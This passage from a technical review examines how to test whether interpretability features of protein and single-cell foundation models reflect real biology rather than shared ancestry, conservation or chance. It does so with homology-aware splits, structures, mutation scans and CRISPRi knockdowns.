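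Using only annotations with experimental evidence codes removes the copied labels, but it doesn't remove the effect of ancestry. If all the proteins tested for an activity belong to one family, a feature that only detects the family still gets a perfect score. Researchers also tend to study related proteins together. Altenhoff and colleagues found that two related genes had more similar annotations when the annotations came from the same article or from articles that shared an author. They therefore compared only annotations from articles with no shared author.

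A random split of proteins into training and test sets puts close relatives in both, so a classifier can label a test protein by its resemblance to a training protein. A homology-aware split first clusters the sequences by similarity and then assigns each whole cluster to one set.

*VFUSE* compares random splits with splits by cluster (30% identity) for classifiers trained on the activations of a protein design model. Its text reports that AUROC was 0.22 higher with random splits in an early block of the network and 0.13 higher in a later one, but the average scores in its results table imply smaller gaps of 0.12 to 0.13 and 0.06 to 0.10. Even the smaller gap is large for the early block. With raw activations, AUROC there fell from 0.72 with random splits to 0.59 with cluster splits, losing more than half of its advantage over chance. The difference between the two blocks is less certain,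 because each test fold had only about 55 examples and scores varied a lot between folds.

Clustering still leaves more distant relatives in both the training and test sets. In *GRIMM*, Babjac and Hoarfrost (2026) built an enzyme benchmark from clusters at 50% identity. For each enzyme function, they kept each cluster on one side of the split. Among training and test sequences that could be aligned, the average similarity was 38.8%, only slightly below the 42.7% for a random split. CLEAN, an enzyme-function predictor, had an F1 of 0.86 on the held-out clusters, but 0.57 and 0.32 on two outside collections with average similarities of 33% and 30%. These collections also contain a different mix of functions, so lower similarity is probably not the only reason for the drop.

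A stricter test is to choose a feature and its threshold on some of the families that share a function, then score the feature on the held-out families. This exposes family-specific features, which will detect nothing in the held-out families. But the split affects only the choice of feature and threshold, because the language model has already trained on sequences from all the families.

Counting families as well as proteins also helps separate learned function from shared ancestry. Suppose 1,000 proteins from five unrelated families share a function, and 600 of them belong to one family. A feature that detects exactly those 600 has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. If each family counts equally, its recall drops to 0.2 and its F1 to 0.33.

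### Proteins that separate ancestry from function

The most direct tests compare proteins that share ancestry but not function, or function but not ancestry. Haptoglobin, a blood protein, is related to trypsin but has lost the residues it would need to cut other proteins. Subtilisin, a bacterial enzyme, cuts proteins using the same three kinds of catalytic residue as trypsin, but it has a different fold and evolved separately. An ideal feature for trypsin's ancestry would therefore activate on trypsin and haptoglobin but not subtilisin, while an ideal feature for its catalytic function would activate on trypsin and subtilisin but not haptoglobin.

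| Protein | Related to trypsin | Cuts proteins | Family detector | Function detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chymotrypsin | Yes | Yes | Active | Active |
| Haptoglobin | Yes | No | Active | Inactive |
| Subtilisin | No | Yes | Inactive | Active |
| Myoglobin | No | No | Inactive | Inactive |

A test set of mostly proteins like chymotrypsin and myoglobin won't distinguish a feature that responds to function from one that responds to shared ancestry. Simon and Zou's feature f/436, which is active in the domain that trypsin and its relatives share, would be a good candidate for testing which of the two a feature responds to.

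Two proteins are too few for a firm conclusion, so the researcher needs many such cases. The Gene Ontology marks some annotations with "NOT" to record evidence that a protein lacks a function its relatives have. Few proteins have these annotations, but those that do are much better negatives than proteins that merely lack an annotation for the function.

Researchers can also compare members of the same family that have different functions. *From Scarce Functional Labels to Label-Aware Generation in Homologous Protein Families* (2025) uses this design to test whether ESM-2 distinguishes relatives with different specificities, such as preferences for different partner molecules. The study trains a simple classifier on the model's last-layer activations, averaged over each protein. Because every protein belongs to the same family, the classifier can't use family membership to predict specificity.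 It could still use subfamily membership, so the data split should keep close relatives together within the family too.

### Similarity search as a baseline

A similarity search finds the annotated proteins most like a new one and copies their labels. Like a profile model, it serves as a baseline that a feature should outperform.

The baseline has to be good. *Homology-based inference sets the bar high for protein function prediction* (Hamp, Kassner and colleagues, 2013) describes search-based methods that three groups of students wrote for the first CAFA contest. After the contest, the researchers tuned and combined these methods, using only data from before its deadline.

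| Method | F1, biological process | F1, molecular function |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' simple search (BLAST) | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Tuned and combined searches | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Best contest entry | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The best entry looks far better than the simple search but only slightly better than the tuned search. Hamp and colleagues found that small choices, such as whether to copy all annotations or only experimental ones, made a large difference.

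For a fair comparison with a feature, the search should copy labels only from the proteins used to choose the feature, and never from the test protein. For residue-level concepts, it can copy each label to the aligned residue. The researcher should then score the feature separately on proteins where the search finds no annotated relative or copies the wrong label. Close resemblance cannot easily explain a good score on these proteins, though the model may still recognise relatives too distant for the search to find.

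Similarity search is a weak baseline for disordered regions, the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. *Discovering molecular features of intrinsically disordered regions* found that sequence similarity predicted the functions of these regions poorly, while protein language models did best among the methods compared. A feature that outperforms similarity search on these regions may still detect only amino acid composition, so it also needs a control for composition.

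### Conserved sequence as biological knowledge

Family features can be informative even though they depend on ancestry. Natural selection removes many mutations that damage a protein, so positions that stay the same across distant relatives are often important for its fold or activity. Biologists rely on this reasoning when they copy a label from one relative to another. A model that learns these conserved positions from raw sequences has learned some biology. When Adams and colleagues changed the activation of family-specific features, the model's predicted sequences changed least at the positions conserved in the family, which is some evidence that the model had learned them.

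Related proteins also resemble each other because they haven't had time to diverge, and databases contain far more sequences from some groups of organisms than from others. *From Likelihood to Fitness* argues that the probability a model assigns to a sequence reflects these effects as well as natural selection, especially in larger models. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that model size, training data and random variation can make this probability deviate from a protein's real fitness.

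Knowing a protein's relatives also helps more with some tasks than with others. In *Structure-Informed Protein Language Model*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave protein language models extra training in recognising distant relatives. The training consistently improved the models' predictions of Enzyme Commission numbers and Gene Ontology terms. Its effect on predicting the measured properties of mutated proteins varied with how closely each property depends on structure.

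If f/436 is active on an unstudied protein, it is worth testing whether that protein cuts other proteins. But until the feature has been checked on proteins such as haptoglobin and subtilisin, "trypsin family domain" is a more accurate label than "protein-cutting activity".

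## Checking features against structures and mutation scans

Software may copy a functional label from trypsin to a relative that has lost the function. Measuring the relative directly avoids this problem. An X-ray structure gives the positions of the relative's atoms, and a mutation experiment shows which changes damage the protein. Researchers can compare features with either measurement without relying on a curator's judgement of what a region does.

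Structures and mutation scans still depend on researchers' choices. Researchers have to decide how close two residues must be to count as touching, and the studies below use cutoffs from 5 to 12 Å. A crystal structure shows one shape of a protein that may have several, and it often leaves out flexible regions. In a mutation scan, researchers choose which property to measure. They also choose which proteins to study, so the bias towards well-studied families remains.

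### Predicting activity from backbone shape

Setlur and colleagues tested whether backbone shape predicts where a feature is active. They represented each residue in the backbone by a single point, its central carbon atom (Cα), and described the 21-residue window around each position with 44 numbers.

Most of these descriptors measure how the chain bends, twists and packs. If **c**ᵢ is the position of the Cα atom of residue *i*, the direction of the chain and its curvature there are

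$$\mathbf{T}_i = \frac{\mathbf{c}_{i+1}-\mathbf{c}_{i-1}}{\|\mathbf{c}_{i+1}-\mathbf{c}_{i-1}\|}, \qquad \kappa_i = \|\mathbf{T}_{i-1}\times\mathbf{T}_i\|$$

The curvature is the sine of the angle through which the chain turns from one residue to the next. Another descriptor is the straight-line distance between the ends of the window divided by the length of the path along the chain, which is about 0.4 for a helix and nearly 0.9 for an extended strand. Others count residues from elsewhere in the protein that lie within 8 or 12 Å. The five non-geometric descriptors among the 44 give the share of certain amino acids in the window, such as charged or aromatic ones.

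For each feature, Setlur and colleagues took up to 500 of the proteins that activated it most strongly. They counted the feature as active at a residue if its activation was in the top fifth of its non-zero values. They then trained a classifier made of 80 small decision trees to predict the active residues from the 44 descriptors. To estimate chance performance, they shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times and rescored the predictions. The structures came from AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins.

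This test covers only proteins in which the feature is strongly active, so it can't show whether the same shape activates the feature in other proteins. Suppose a feature marks one loop in a single enzyme family. The loop has a similar shape in every member, so the classifier can learn to find it even if thousands of similar loops in other proteins don't activate the feature. Setlur and colleagues took at most one protein from each cluster at 30% sequence identity, which removes close relatives but not distant ones. A stricter test would include similar shapes from unrelated proteins as negatives.

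The classifiers were also tested on 50,000 families of proteins from environmental samples, most of which lack annotations. At layer 4, 376 features (3.7% of the dictionary) had a median PR-AUC above 0.5 on these proteins, so their link with shape holds well beyond the proteins used to find it. One of them, f/8518, marks twisted β-sheets and scored 0.62 on Swiss-Prot and 0.73 on six environmental families.

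### Significant but weak associations

In every layer, a high share of features had a significant association, but far fewer had a strong one. The last two columns give shares of the whole dictionary.

| Layer of ESM-2 8M | Significant association | Significant, with PR-AUC above 0.3 | Significant, with PR-AUC above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 17.0% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 94.5% | 7.7% | 1.5% |

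Layer 6 had the largest number of significant features but fewer than half as many strong ones as layer 4, so which layer is the most geometric depends on the criterion used.

Such a weak association can still be highly significant. Suppose a feature is active at 1% of residues, always inside a helix, and helices make up 40% of residues. A classifier that recognises helices perfectly will find every active residue, but only 2.5% of the residues it picks will be active (0.01 / 0.40). Its PR-AUC is therefore about 0.025, or 2.5 times the chance level. With 1,500 active residues among 150,000, shuffled labels would almost never score that high, so the result is highly significant. But "active in helices" is a poor description of a feature that is inactive at 39 of every 40 helix residues. Adding more proteins would make the result more significant without improving the description.

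The permutation test also can't separate strong associations from weak ones. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101, and any feature that scores above every shuffle gets this value, whether the margin is narrow or wide.

Shuffling residues one at a time probably also made chance scores vary less than they should. Feature activity and the classifier's scores both come in runs, the scores because neighbouring windows share 20 of their 21 residues, and shuffling breaks up the runs of activity. Position in the protein, such as being in the last tenth, was significantly associated with 79% of layer 4 features, which suggests that significance was too easy to reach.

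Two other checks were more reassuring. When Setlur and colleagues retrained the layer 4 classifiers on shuffled labels, a stricter null, the number of significant features fell by only about 0.3%. Among features with a PR-AUC above 0.3, the classifiers relied mostly on the geometric descriptors rather than the five for amino acid composition.

### Separating features that share a label

Geometry can also show differences that database labels don't capture. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) tested whether the structures around a feature's active residues had a similar shape in different proteins. The neighbourhoods it compared were 100 residues long, which is often too coarse to distinguish features that mark different parts of one domain.

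Setlur and colleagues instead compared the classifiers, each of which assigns an importance to each of the 44 descriptors. They called two features distinguishable if the cosine similarity between their classifiers' lists of importances was below 0.5. By this standard, geometry separated features in 71 of the 120 groups of features with the same InterPro label at layer 2, 448 of 578 at layer 4 (77.5%), and 31 of 45 at layer 6.

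The 77.5% needs a baseline. Many descriptors are closely related, such as average curvature in a narrow and a wide window, and a classifier can use either. Two classifiers trained on different proteins for the same feature might therefore assign different importances and count as "distinguishable". Splitting each feature's proteins in half and training a classifier on each half would show how often this happens. The measure can also miss real differences, because the classifiers for a sharp-bend feature and a straight-stretch feature might both rely on curvature.

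More direct evidence shows that the four features matching the histidine kinase and HSP90 domain mark different places, whatever the classifiers rely on. In one protein, one feature covers the middle of a helical region, another covers its two ends, a third covers the connecting stretches, and the fourth covers a later helical region. Setlur and colleagues compared the features on shared proteins and found no overlap in 80.6% of cases.

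### Removing features and watching the contacts

A feature may track a shape without influencing what the model predicts. ESM-2 8M predicts which residues touch, though not a full structure, so Setlur and colleagues reduced features at layer 4, ran the rest of the model and compared the predicted contacts before and after.

They began with f/373. The most important descriptor for this feature is how far apart in the chain nearby residues are. In 20 proteins, they reduced the feature in steps from full strength to zero, and the same property of the predicted contacts changed steadily along with it. The largest changes were between residues roughly 13 to 48 positions apart. (The study's main text describes a drop in these contacts, but a figure caption describes a rise.)

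In a larger experiment with 200 features and 947 proteins, removing a feature often shifted its main descriptor more than removing a control feature of similar sparsity did. This is evidence that some of the features affect which residues the model predicts are touching. It doesn't show that the protein's full predicted structure would change in the same way. Testing that would require a model that outputs a structure.

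### When the structures are predictions

Checking features against AlphaFold structures brings back some of the circularity of copied labels. If two positions in a protein touch, related proteins with a mutation at one often have a compensating mutation at the other. AlphaFold uses these patterns to predict the structure, and ESM-2 can learn them from the same protein families. A feature could therefore match a predicted structure because both reflect the same pattern in the sequences, even where the real protein has a different shape.

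Setlur and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven proteins with crystal structures. The PR-AUC changed by at most about 0.03, for example from 0.725 with the predicted structure to 0.694 with the crystal structure. But six of the predictions were within about 1.5 Å of the crystal structure, so the scores could hardly have differed. The seventh was off by about 5 Å, and its PR-AUC was 0.30 with the prediction and 0.28 with the crystal structure, based on only 12 active residues. A more informative check would use many proteins that AlphaFold predicts incorrectly, or proteins with few known relatives.

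Another way to study the role of structure is to give it to the model. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compares ESM-2 with ESM-3, which can take in a protein's structure as well as its sequence. Of the features, 78% had a counterpart in the other model, compared with 14.2% in a permutation null. The features that responded most to structural input resembled ESM-2's features more closely than the rest did. Sequence alone therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn many of the features that structural input activates.

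### MotifAE and experimentally verified motifs

Short motifs are hard to match, partly because features often activate on scattered single residues. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model*, changed the training of the autoencoder to address this. Their method, MotifAE, adds a third term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \frac{\beta}{n-3}\sum_{i=1}^{n-3}\min_{1\le j\le 3}\|\mathbf{f}_{i+j}-\mathbf{f}_i\|_1$$

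Here **f**ᵢ is the list of feature activations at residue *i*, and *n* is the length of the protein. In practice they use a smooth approximation of the minimum. The new term is small if at least one of the next three residues has similar activations. Hou, Liu and Shen trained a dictionary of 40,960 features on the last layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and, for comparison, an ordinary autoencoder. Both had about 46 active features per residue.

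The MotifAE paper compared features from MotifAE and an ordinary autoencoder with 270 motifs from the ELM database, using only regions that experiments had confirmed. Curators still decided which experiments to include, but none of the labels were copied from related proteins. When the feature with the highest AUROC was chosen for each motif, the median AUROC was 0.88 for MotifAE and 0.80 for the ordinary autoencoder.

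Each of these scores is the best of 40,960 features, and the study gives no chance level. Some motifs had only 20 verified residues. If every feature had random, distinct values at all residues, the AUROC for 20 residues would have a standard deviation of about 0.065, and the best feature would reach about 0.77. If every feature were active on a random 0.1% of residues, which is close to the real average, the best would be active on two of the 20 and score about 0.55. Real features vary in how often they are active, so the chance level for a small motif could be anywhere in this range. It could be even higher if features activate on runs of adjacent residues, because a single run can cover a whole copy of a motif by chance.

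MotifAE encourages such runs, so its chance level is probably higher than the ordinary autoencoder's. Activity on more of a motif's residues also raises AUROC directly. For a feature that is either on or off and has almost no false positives, an AUROC of 0.80 means it covers 60% of the motif's residues, and 0.88 means 76%. The improvement could therefore come from covering more of each motif rather than recognising motifs better. One could test this by spreading the ordinary features' activations to neighbouring residues after training and measuring how much of the gap remains.

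A test on solved structures in the first version of the study shows a similar pattern. Hou and colleagues looked for features that mark where two copies of the same protein touch, using 1,565 pairs and choosing the best feature for each pair. The median AUROC was 0.73 overall and 0.82 for interfaces of 5 to 25 residues. Small interfaces may be easier to capture, but picking the best of thousands of features would also raise scores when there are fewer residues to match.

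Position explains some of the best motif matches. One feature, f27416, had a median AUROC of 0.97 for 25 motifs that occur only at the end of a protein, but it did not predict the other motifs. It was also active at the end of 39% of randomly chosen proteins. A rule that picks the last few residues of every protein might do almost as well, so it would be a useful baseline for these motifs.

### What a mutation scan measures

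A deep mutational scan measures the effects of many single amino acid changes in one protein. *Prediction of Function Determining and Buried Residues Through Analysis of Saturation Mutagenesis* outlines the usual steps. Researchers make a library of variants, apply a selection that favours working proteins, and sequence the library before and after. A typical score for a variant is

$$s = \log_2\frac{n_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{before}}} - \log_2\frac{n^{\text{wt}}_{\text{after}}}{n^{\text{wt}}_{\text{before}}}$$

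where *n* is the number of times the variant appears and "wt" marks the unmutated protein, or wild type. If a variant drops from 100 copies to 50 while the wild type rises from 1,000 to 2,000, its score is −2, meaning that it did four times worse.

The meaning of a mutation scan's score depends on what the experiment selects for. A stability scan measures how well the protein stays folded, a binding scan how well it attaches to a partner, and a growth scan how well cells that need the protein multiply. A mutation that unfolds the protein will usually lower all three scores. *Predicting a Protein's Stability under a Million Mutations* (2023) reports some evidence of this overlap, since adding a stability predictor to evolutionary models improved predictions for a wide range of scans, including ones for activity and growth. A feature that correlates with a binding scan may therefore mark residues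 that hold the protein together rather than those that touch the partner.

The standard collection of scans is *ProteinGym*, in which Notin, Kollasch and colleagues assembled 217 scans of amino acid substitutions, covering properties such as binding, stability, viral replication and drug resistance. They favoured scans that are likely to reflect a protein's role in the organism's survival. Most comparisons use Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, because a protein's function and an organism's fitness often aren't linearly related. They average the results within each type of property before averaging across types, so that the many stability scans don't dominate. ProteinGym remains in wide use, although *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) also uses a larger collection of 905 scans.

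### Matching features to 177 scans

*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the revised version of the MotifAE study, uses mutation scans from ProteinGym to test whether features mark important residues. It averages the effects of all mutations at each residue and correlates this average with each feature's activation. Across the 177 scans with enough data, MotifAE's best feature for each scan had a median Spearman correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary autoencoder's. MotifAE did better on 80% of the scans.

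| Property measured | MotifAE | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Activity | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Organismal fitness | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The study tested only features that were active on at least 30% of the protein's residues. With 46 active features per residue, at most about 150 features can meet this condition (46 / 0.30). If all 40,960 features had been candidates, chance could have produced correlations as large as those reported, since the best of 40,960 random rankings would have a correlation of about 0.41 for a protein of 100 residues. The table gives the correlation expected for the best of 150 random rankings.

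| Residues in the scan | Expected best correlation by chance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.15 |

These figures assume that residues are independent. Both activations and mutation effects tend to be similar at neighbouring residues, so the true chance levels are higher, probably by a larger margin for MotifAE. A correlation of 0.41 would be good evidence in a protein of 300 residues but no evidence in one of 20, the smallest size the study allowed.

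The results for one feature, f8824, are more convincing because they don't involve picking a new feature for each scan. Its median correlation was 0.36, slightly above the 0.33 that the ordinary autoencoder reached using a different feature for every scan, and this is hard to explain by chance. But a feature that does well across scans of many different properties probably marks residues that matter in general rather than those with a particular function.

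### Conservation as a baseline

Conservation is the most obvious general property of this kind. Natural selection preserves positions where most changes are harmful, so conservation predicts much of a mutation scan's results without information about why a residue matters. MotifAE decomposes the layer from which ESM-2 predicts amino acids, so some of its features probably track conservation.

The revised MotifAE study acknowledges that conservation scores do at least as well as the best single feature. It argues that features are still useful because a conservation score can't show whether a residue matters for stability, binding or something else. That is a fair argument, but matching features to mutation scans one at a time doesn't show that the features can distinguish between these reasons.

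Several methods listed on PyPI's *ProteinGym* page are suitable baselines. The simplest resembles a profile model. Another, RSALOR, combines conservation with how exposed a residue is to water.

A partial correlation measures what a feature adds to conservation. If *r* with subscripts *f*, *m* and *c* stands for the rank correlations between the feature, the mutation effects and conservation, then

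$$r_{fm\cdot c} = \frac{r_{fm} - r_{fc}\,r_{mc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fc}^2)(1-r_{mc}^2)}}$$

Suppose mutation effects have a correlation of 0.41 with a feature and 0.45 with conservation. If the feature's correlation with conservation is 0.7, its partial correlation with the mutation effects, controlling for conservation, is only 0.15. If the feature's correlation with conservation is 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.37, and most of the feature's signal is separate from conservation.

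Researchers need to calculate this baseline for each scan because it varies a lot. *Deep mutational scanning of the RNase III-like domain in Trypanosoma brucei* compared a scan of one protein with the protein's conservation across 42 related species and found no appreciable linear correlation. A feature that predicted the results of such a scan would be especially interesting.

### Selecting features with measured data

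Scans can also help choose features for a specific property. Hou, Liu and Shen used stability measurements for 412 protein domains to learn an on/off switch for each MotifAE feature. They adjusted the switches until the model's predictions, computed from only the features left on, ranked mutations much as the measurements did. This left 1,404 features, which tended to be active at residues buried inside the protein, where mutations often disrupt folding.

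On test domains with less than 30% sequence identity to the training domains, the median correlation with measured stability was 0.61, compared with 0.44 for ESM-2. The gain was largest for the 135 domains with no relatives in ESM-2's training data, many of them designed by people, where the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.57. Family conservation can't easily explain that gain. However, ESM-2 had no stability measurements to learn from, so a fairer comparison would fit neurons or a linear probe to the same training data.

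Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, trained ESM-2 8M further on the measured melting temperatures of 522 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. They then decomposed the model's last layer into features and looked for ones that predicted melting temperature. Some features marked known stabilising elements, such as the cysteines in disulfide bonds. Murakami and colleagues note that the features aren't independent of the measured temperatures, because the model had already been trained on them. They also tested selected residues with physical simulations, which supported some of the hypotheses drawn from the features, but the simulations began from structures predicted by AlphaFold.

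### Silenced features and loss of function

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) matched features to database annotations such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". It then ran ESM-2 on mutated proteins and counted the residue positions where a matched feature's activation was lower than in the unmutated protein. The higher this count, the more function the protein had lost in the mutation scan. The study did not use the scans to choose the features, so they provide an independent test of whether the labelled features relate to function.

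In five scans of kinase activity, feature silencing was concentrated in subdomain IX, which kinases are known to need for their activity. This is more specific than a general link between silencing and damage, since the features could have been silenced anywhere in the kinase.

Conservation could still explain much of the overall trend. A mutation at a highly conserved position gives ESM-2 an unusual sequence, which may weaken many features at once, whatever their labels. The count should therefore be compared with the model's own score for the mutation,

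$$\mathrm{LLR} = \log p(\text{mutant amino acid}) - \log p(\text{original amino acid})$$

and with the same count for features that match no annotation. If unlabelled features predict the damage equally well, the labels add nothing.

Comparing different mutations at the same residue would be an even stricter test. The residue's conservation is the same for all of them, so it can't explain why one substitution stops the ATP-binding feature from activating and destroys the kinase's activity while another does neither. The substituted amino acids still differ in how often they occur in related proteins, so the model's score for each mutation is still needed as a baseline.

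## Checking features against perturbation experiments

Mutation scans change a single protein, but biologists can also turn down one gene in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. Interpretability researchers intervene on a model instead, by switching a feature off or turning it up. Both are often called causal tests, but the first measures a gene's effect on the cell, while the second measures a feature's effect on the model.

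### Changing the cell and changing the model

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) is a common way to reduce a gene's activity. A guide RNA leads a disabled form of the DNA-cutting protein Cas9 to the gene, where a repressor attached to the Cas9 blocks the gene's transcription. Sequencing the RNA in each cell then shows which other genes became more or less active.

Suppose a feature is labeled "targets of GATA1". A researcher can knock down GATA1 in real cells and run the cells' measured expression through the model. If the feature's activity changes and its top genes are mostly known GATA1 targets, this supports the label. But the model's input already includes the effects of the knockdown, so a feature that only tracks the expression of those genes would pass too. The test therefore can't show that the model could have predicted the change.

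Switching the feature off while keeping the input the same tests whether the model uses the feature. If the predictions for GATA1's targets change, the feature contributes to them. This isn't evidence that GATA1 regulates those genes, though, because no cell has been altered. Replacing a gene's value in the model's input, as Claye and colleagues did, doesn't provide that evidence either.

Combining the two gives a stronger test, which compares the changes a model predicts without the feature with the changes measured after the knockdown.

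### The Geneformer and scGPT atlas

Kendiukhov's March 2026 atlas has a TopK dictionary for every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, with 32 features active for each gene in a cell. Geneformer's 18 dictionaries have 4,608 features each, and scGPT's 12 have 2,048 each. The Geneformer dictionaries were trained on 2,000 unperturbed cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT dictionaries on 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells.

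Kendiukhov labelled each feature by testing its top 20 genes for enrichment in five databases. Of Geneformer's 82,525 live features, 43,241 (52.4%) had at least one significant term, as did 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. Geneformer's share fell from 59% in the first layer to 45% in layer 8, then rose to 56% by layer 11. The totals combine separate dictionaries for each layer, so a concept that Geneformer represents in every layer can be counted 18 times.

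### Knocking down 48 transcription factors

Kendiukhov's next test was much harder to pass. It used 100 knockdowns from a large CRISPRi screen of K562 cells. Of the 100 genes knocked down, 48 encode transcription factors whose known targets appear in TRRUST, a database of regulatory relationships.

For each knockdown, Kendiukhov ran 20 cells through Geneformer and decomposed the activations at layer 11. A feature counted as responding if its activity differed significantly from a baseline of 100,000 gene positions in control cells, with an effect size above 0.5. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov then tested the top genes of the responding features for enrichment in the factor's known targets.

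Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 produced a response in at least one feature, with an average of 2.54 responding features. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) had a response specific to their known targets, far below the study's goal of 30%. If each factor had a 5% chance of a false match, we would expect an average of 2.4 to pass by chance.

The 92% also needs a baseline. Each cell contributes about 2,000 gene positions, which aren't independent, so any 20 cells might differ significantly from the controls. Running the same test on groups of 20 unperturbed cells would show how often this happens.

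### Why so few factors passed

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes regulate which. The main evidence comes from a second set of dictionaries, trained half on K562 cells and half on cells from other tissues. At layer 11, 5 of the 48 factors passed (10.4%), and fewer passed at the three other layers tested. Kendiukhov argues that the limit must lie in the model, since training the dictionaries on more varied cells barely helped.

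That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. None of the three factors that passed with the first dictionary passed with the second. Chance matches could easily produce this result, since random sets of three and five factors out of 48 share only 0.3 factors on average. The second experiment changed only the dictionary's training data, which leaves other explanations open.

One is the database, since TRRUST lists only a fraction of real regulatory relationships.

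The cell line may also limit the test, because the recorded relationships can differ between cell types and K562 cells may not use many of them. The new dictionaries were trained on other tissues, but the knockdown cells were still K562. Weak responses are also hard to detect with twenty cells per factor.

The dictionary could also be at fault. Kendiukhov tried only one dictionary size and one sparsity level, and a regulatory programme spread over several features might not put enough targets in any single feature's top 20. A linear probe trained to tell a factor's targets from other genes would show whether the activations hold the information.

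The most useful missing control would leave out the model, take the genes whose measured expression changed most after each knockdown, and test them for the same TRRUST targets. If only a few factors passed, the cells or the database would be the main limit, and no feature could be expected to do much better. If 30 passed, the model or the dictionary would be losing the information.

### Tracing effects between features

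Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, followed up by switching features off and measuring what happened to features in later layers. If Δ is the change in a later feature's activity, the size of the effect is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta \text{ across cells}}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta}$$

Kendiukhov counted a link between two features if |*d*| was above 0.5 and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of cells. Switching off 120 well-annotated Geneformer features, one at a time in 200 K562 cells, produced 52,116 links. In 80% of them, the later feature became less active. Kendiukhov calls these links "inhibitory", although biologists would call a gene an activator if removing it lowered another gene's activity.

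To measure biological coherence, Kendiukhov took the links whose two features both had annotations and counted how many shared at least one database term. The share was 52.9%, which the study describes as far above chance without calculating a chance level. Annotated Geneformer features have about eight terms each. If each of a later feature's eight terms had a 9% chance of also appearing on the first feature, the pair would share at least one term 53% of the time:

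$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^8 \approx 0.53$$

A chance of 9% is plausible because Kendiukhov chose the first features for their rich annotations, and some pairs shared more than 100 terms. The share also depended on the dictionary. With the multi-tissue dictionaries it was 68.8% in K562 cells and 68.5% in cells from other tissues. A better test would shuffle the later features among others with a similar number of terms.

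The study also reports that when some features were switched off, 91–95% of the other features affected were ones that co-activation statistics had already linked to the earlier layer. But the statistics linked about 90–95% of all live features in the later layers to that layer, so the overlap is what chance would give.

Kendiukhov then used each feature's top ten genes to turn the links into predictions about pairs of genes, and compared these with CRISPRi measurements. Across 282,250 pairs, the predicted and measured changes had the same sign 56.4% of the time. This small advantage over 50% may only reflect an imbalance between increases and decreases. For example, if 80% of the predicted changes and 60% of the measured ones were decreases, random pairing would give 56% agreement. The sizes of the predicted and measured changes were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.038). For 36 of the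 599 knocked-down genes, the predicted targets were enriched among the genes that responded (uncorrected *p* < 0.05), compared with about 30 expected by chance.

This result suggests more strongly than the first test that the features hold little regulatory information, because it doesn't depend on TRRUST. It isn't decisive, since features with similar top genes reflect shared expression, and lists of ten genes are a crude way to turn links between features into predictions about genes.

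Choosing well-annotated features could also have missed important ones. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore traced all 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough. Of the 20 features with the most links, 8 (40%) had no annotation, compared with 46% of all traced features, so having an annotation doesn't indicate how much the model relies on a feature.

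### Independent checks from late 2026

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, avoided the problem of incomplete databases by simulating cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network. They trained scGPT from scratch on these cells, connected it to a network that predicts the effects of perturbations, and traced each prediction back to the model's inputs. They did not use sparse autoencoders.

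Expression changes in the simulated cells matched the network much better than anything derived from the model, so the model had missed information in the data. One of the scores traced back to the inputs identified direct targets slightly but significantly better than chance, though it didn't show whether the effects were increases or decreases.

They also imitated a sparse database by revealing, for each perturbed gene, only which of the six most changed genes were its direct targets. All the scores beat randomly chosen targets, but none clearly beat a rewired network in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. A feature test that uses TRRUST should therefore include a rewired version of TRRUST.

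*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors built on scGPT and two other models, using CRISPRi data from four cell lines. The average correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.34 to 0.44, about the same as for a linear regression on the same inputs. For knockdowns whose effects were unlike any in the training data, the correlation fell to 0.07 to 0.14. The predictors did well on a ribosomal gene, for example, because knocking down other ribosomal genes has similar effects. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned which genes regulate which. But the weakness may be in the part of the predictor trained on perturbations rather than in scGPT itself.

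Results can also fail to carry over between cell lines. Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, used Geneformer's activations to predict how strongly a knockdown had affected its target gene. In stem cells, the activations explained 15% of the variance, while random vectors of the same dimension explained none. The same predictor's rank correlation with the measured effect was negative in K562 cells (−0.27) and in a retinal cell line (−0.14). In the stem cell data, the number of cells per knockdown alone explained 43% of the variance in effect size. Comparisons between knockdowns should therefore use equal numbers of cells, as the atlas did.

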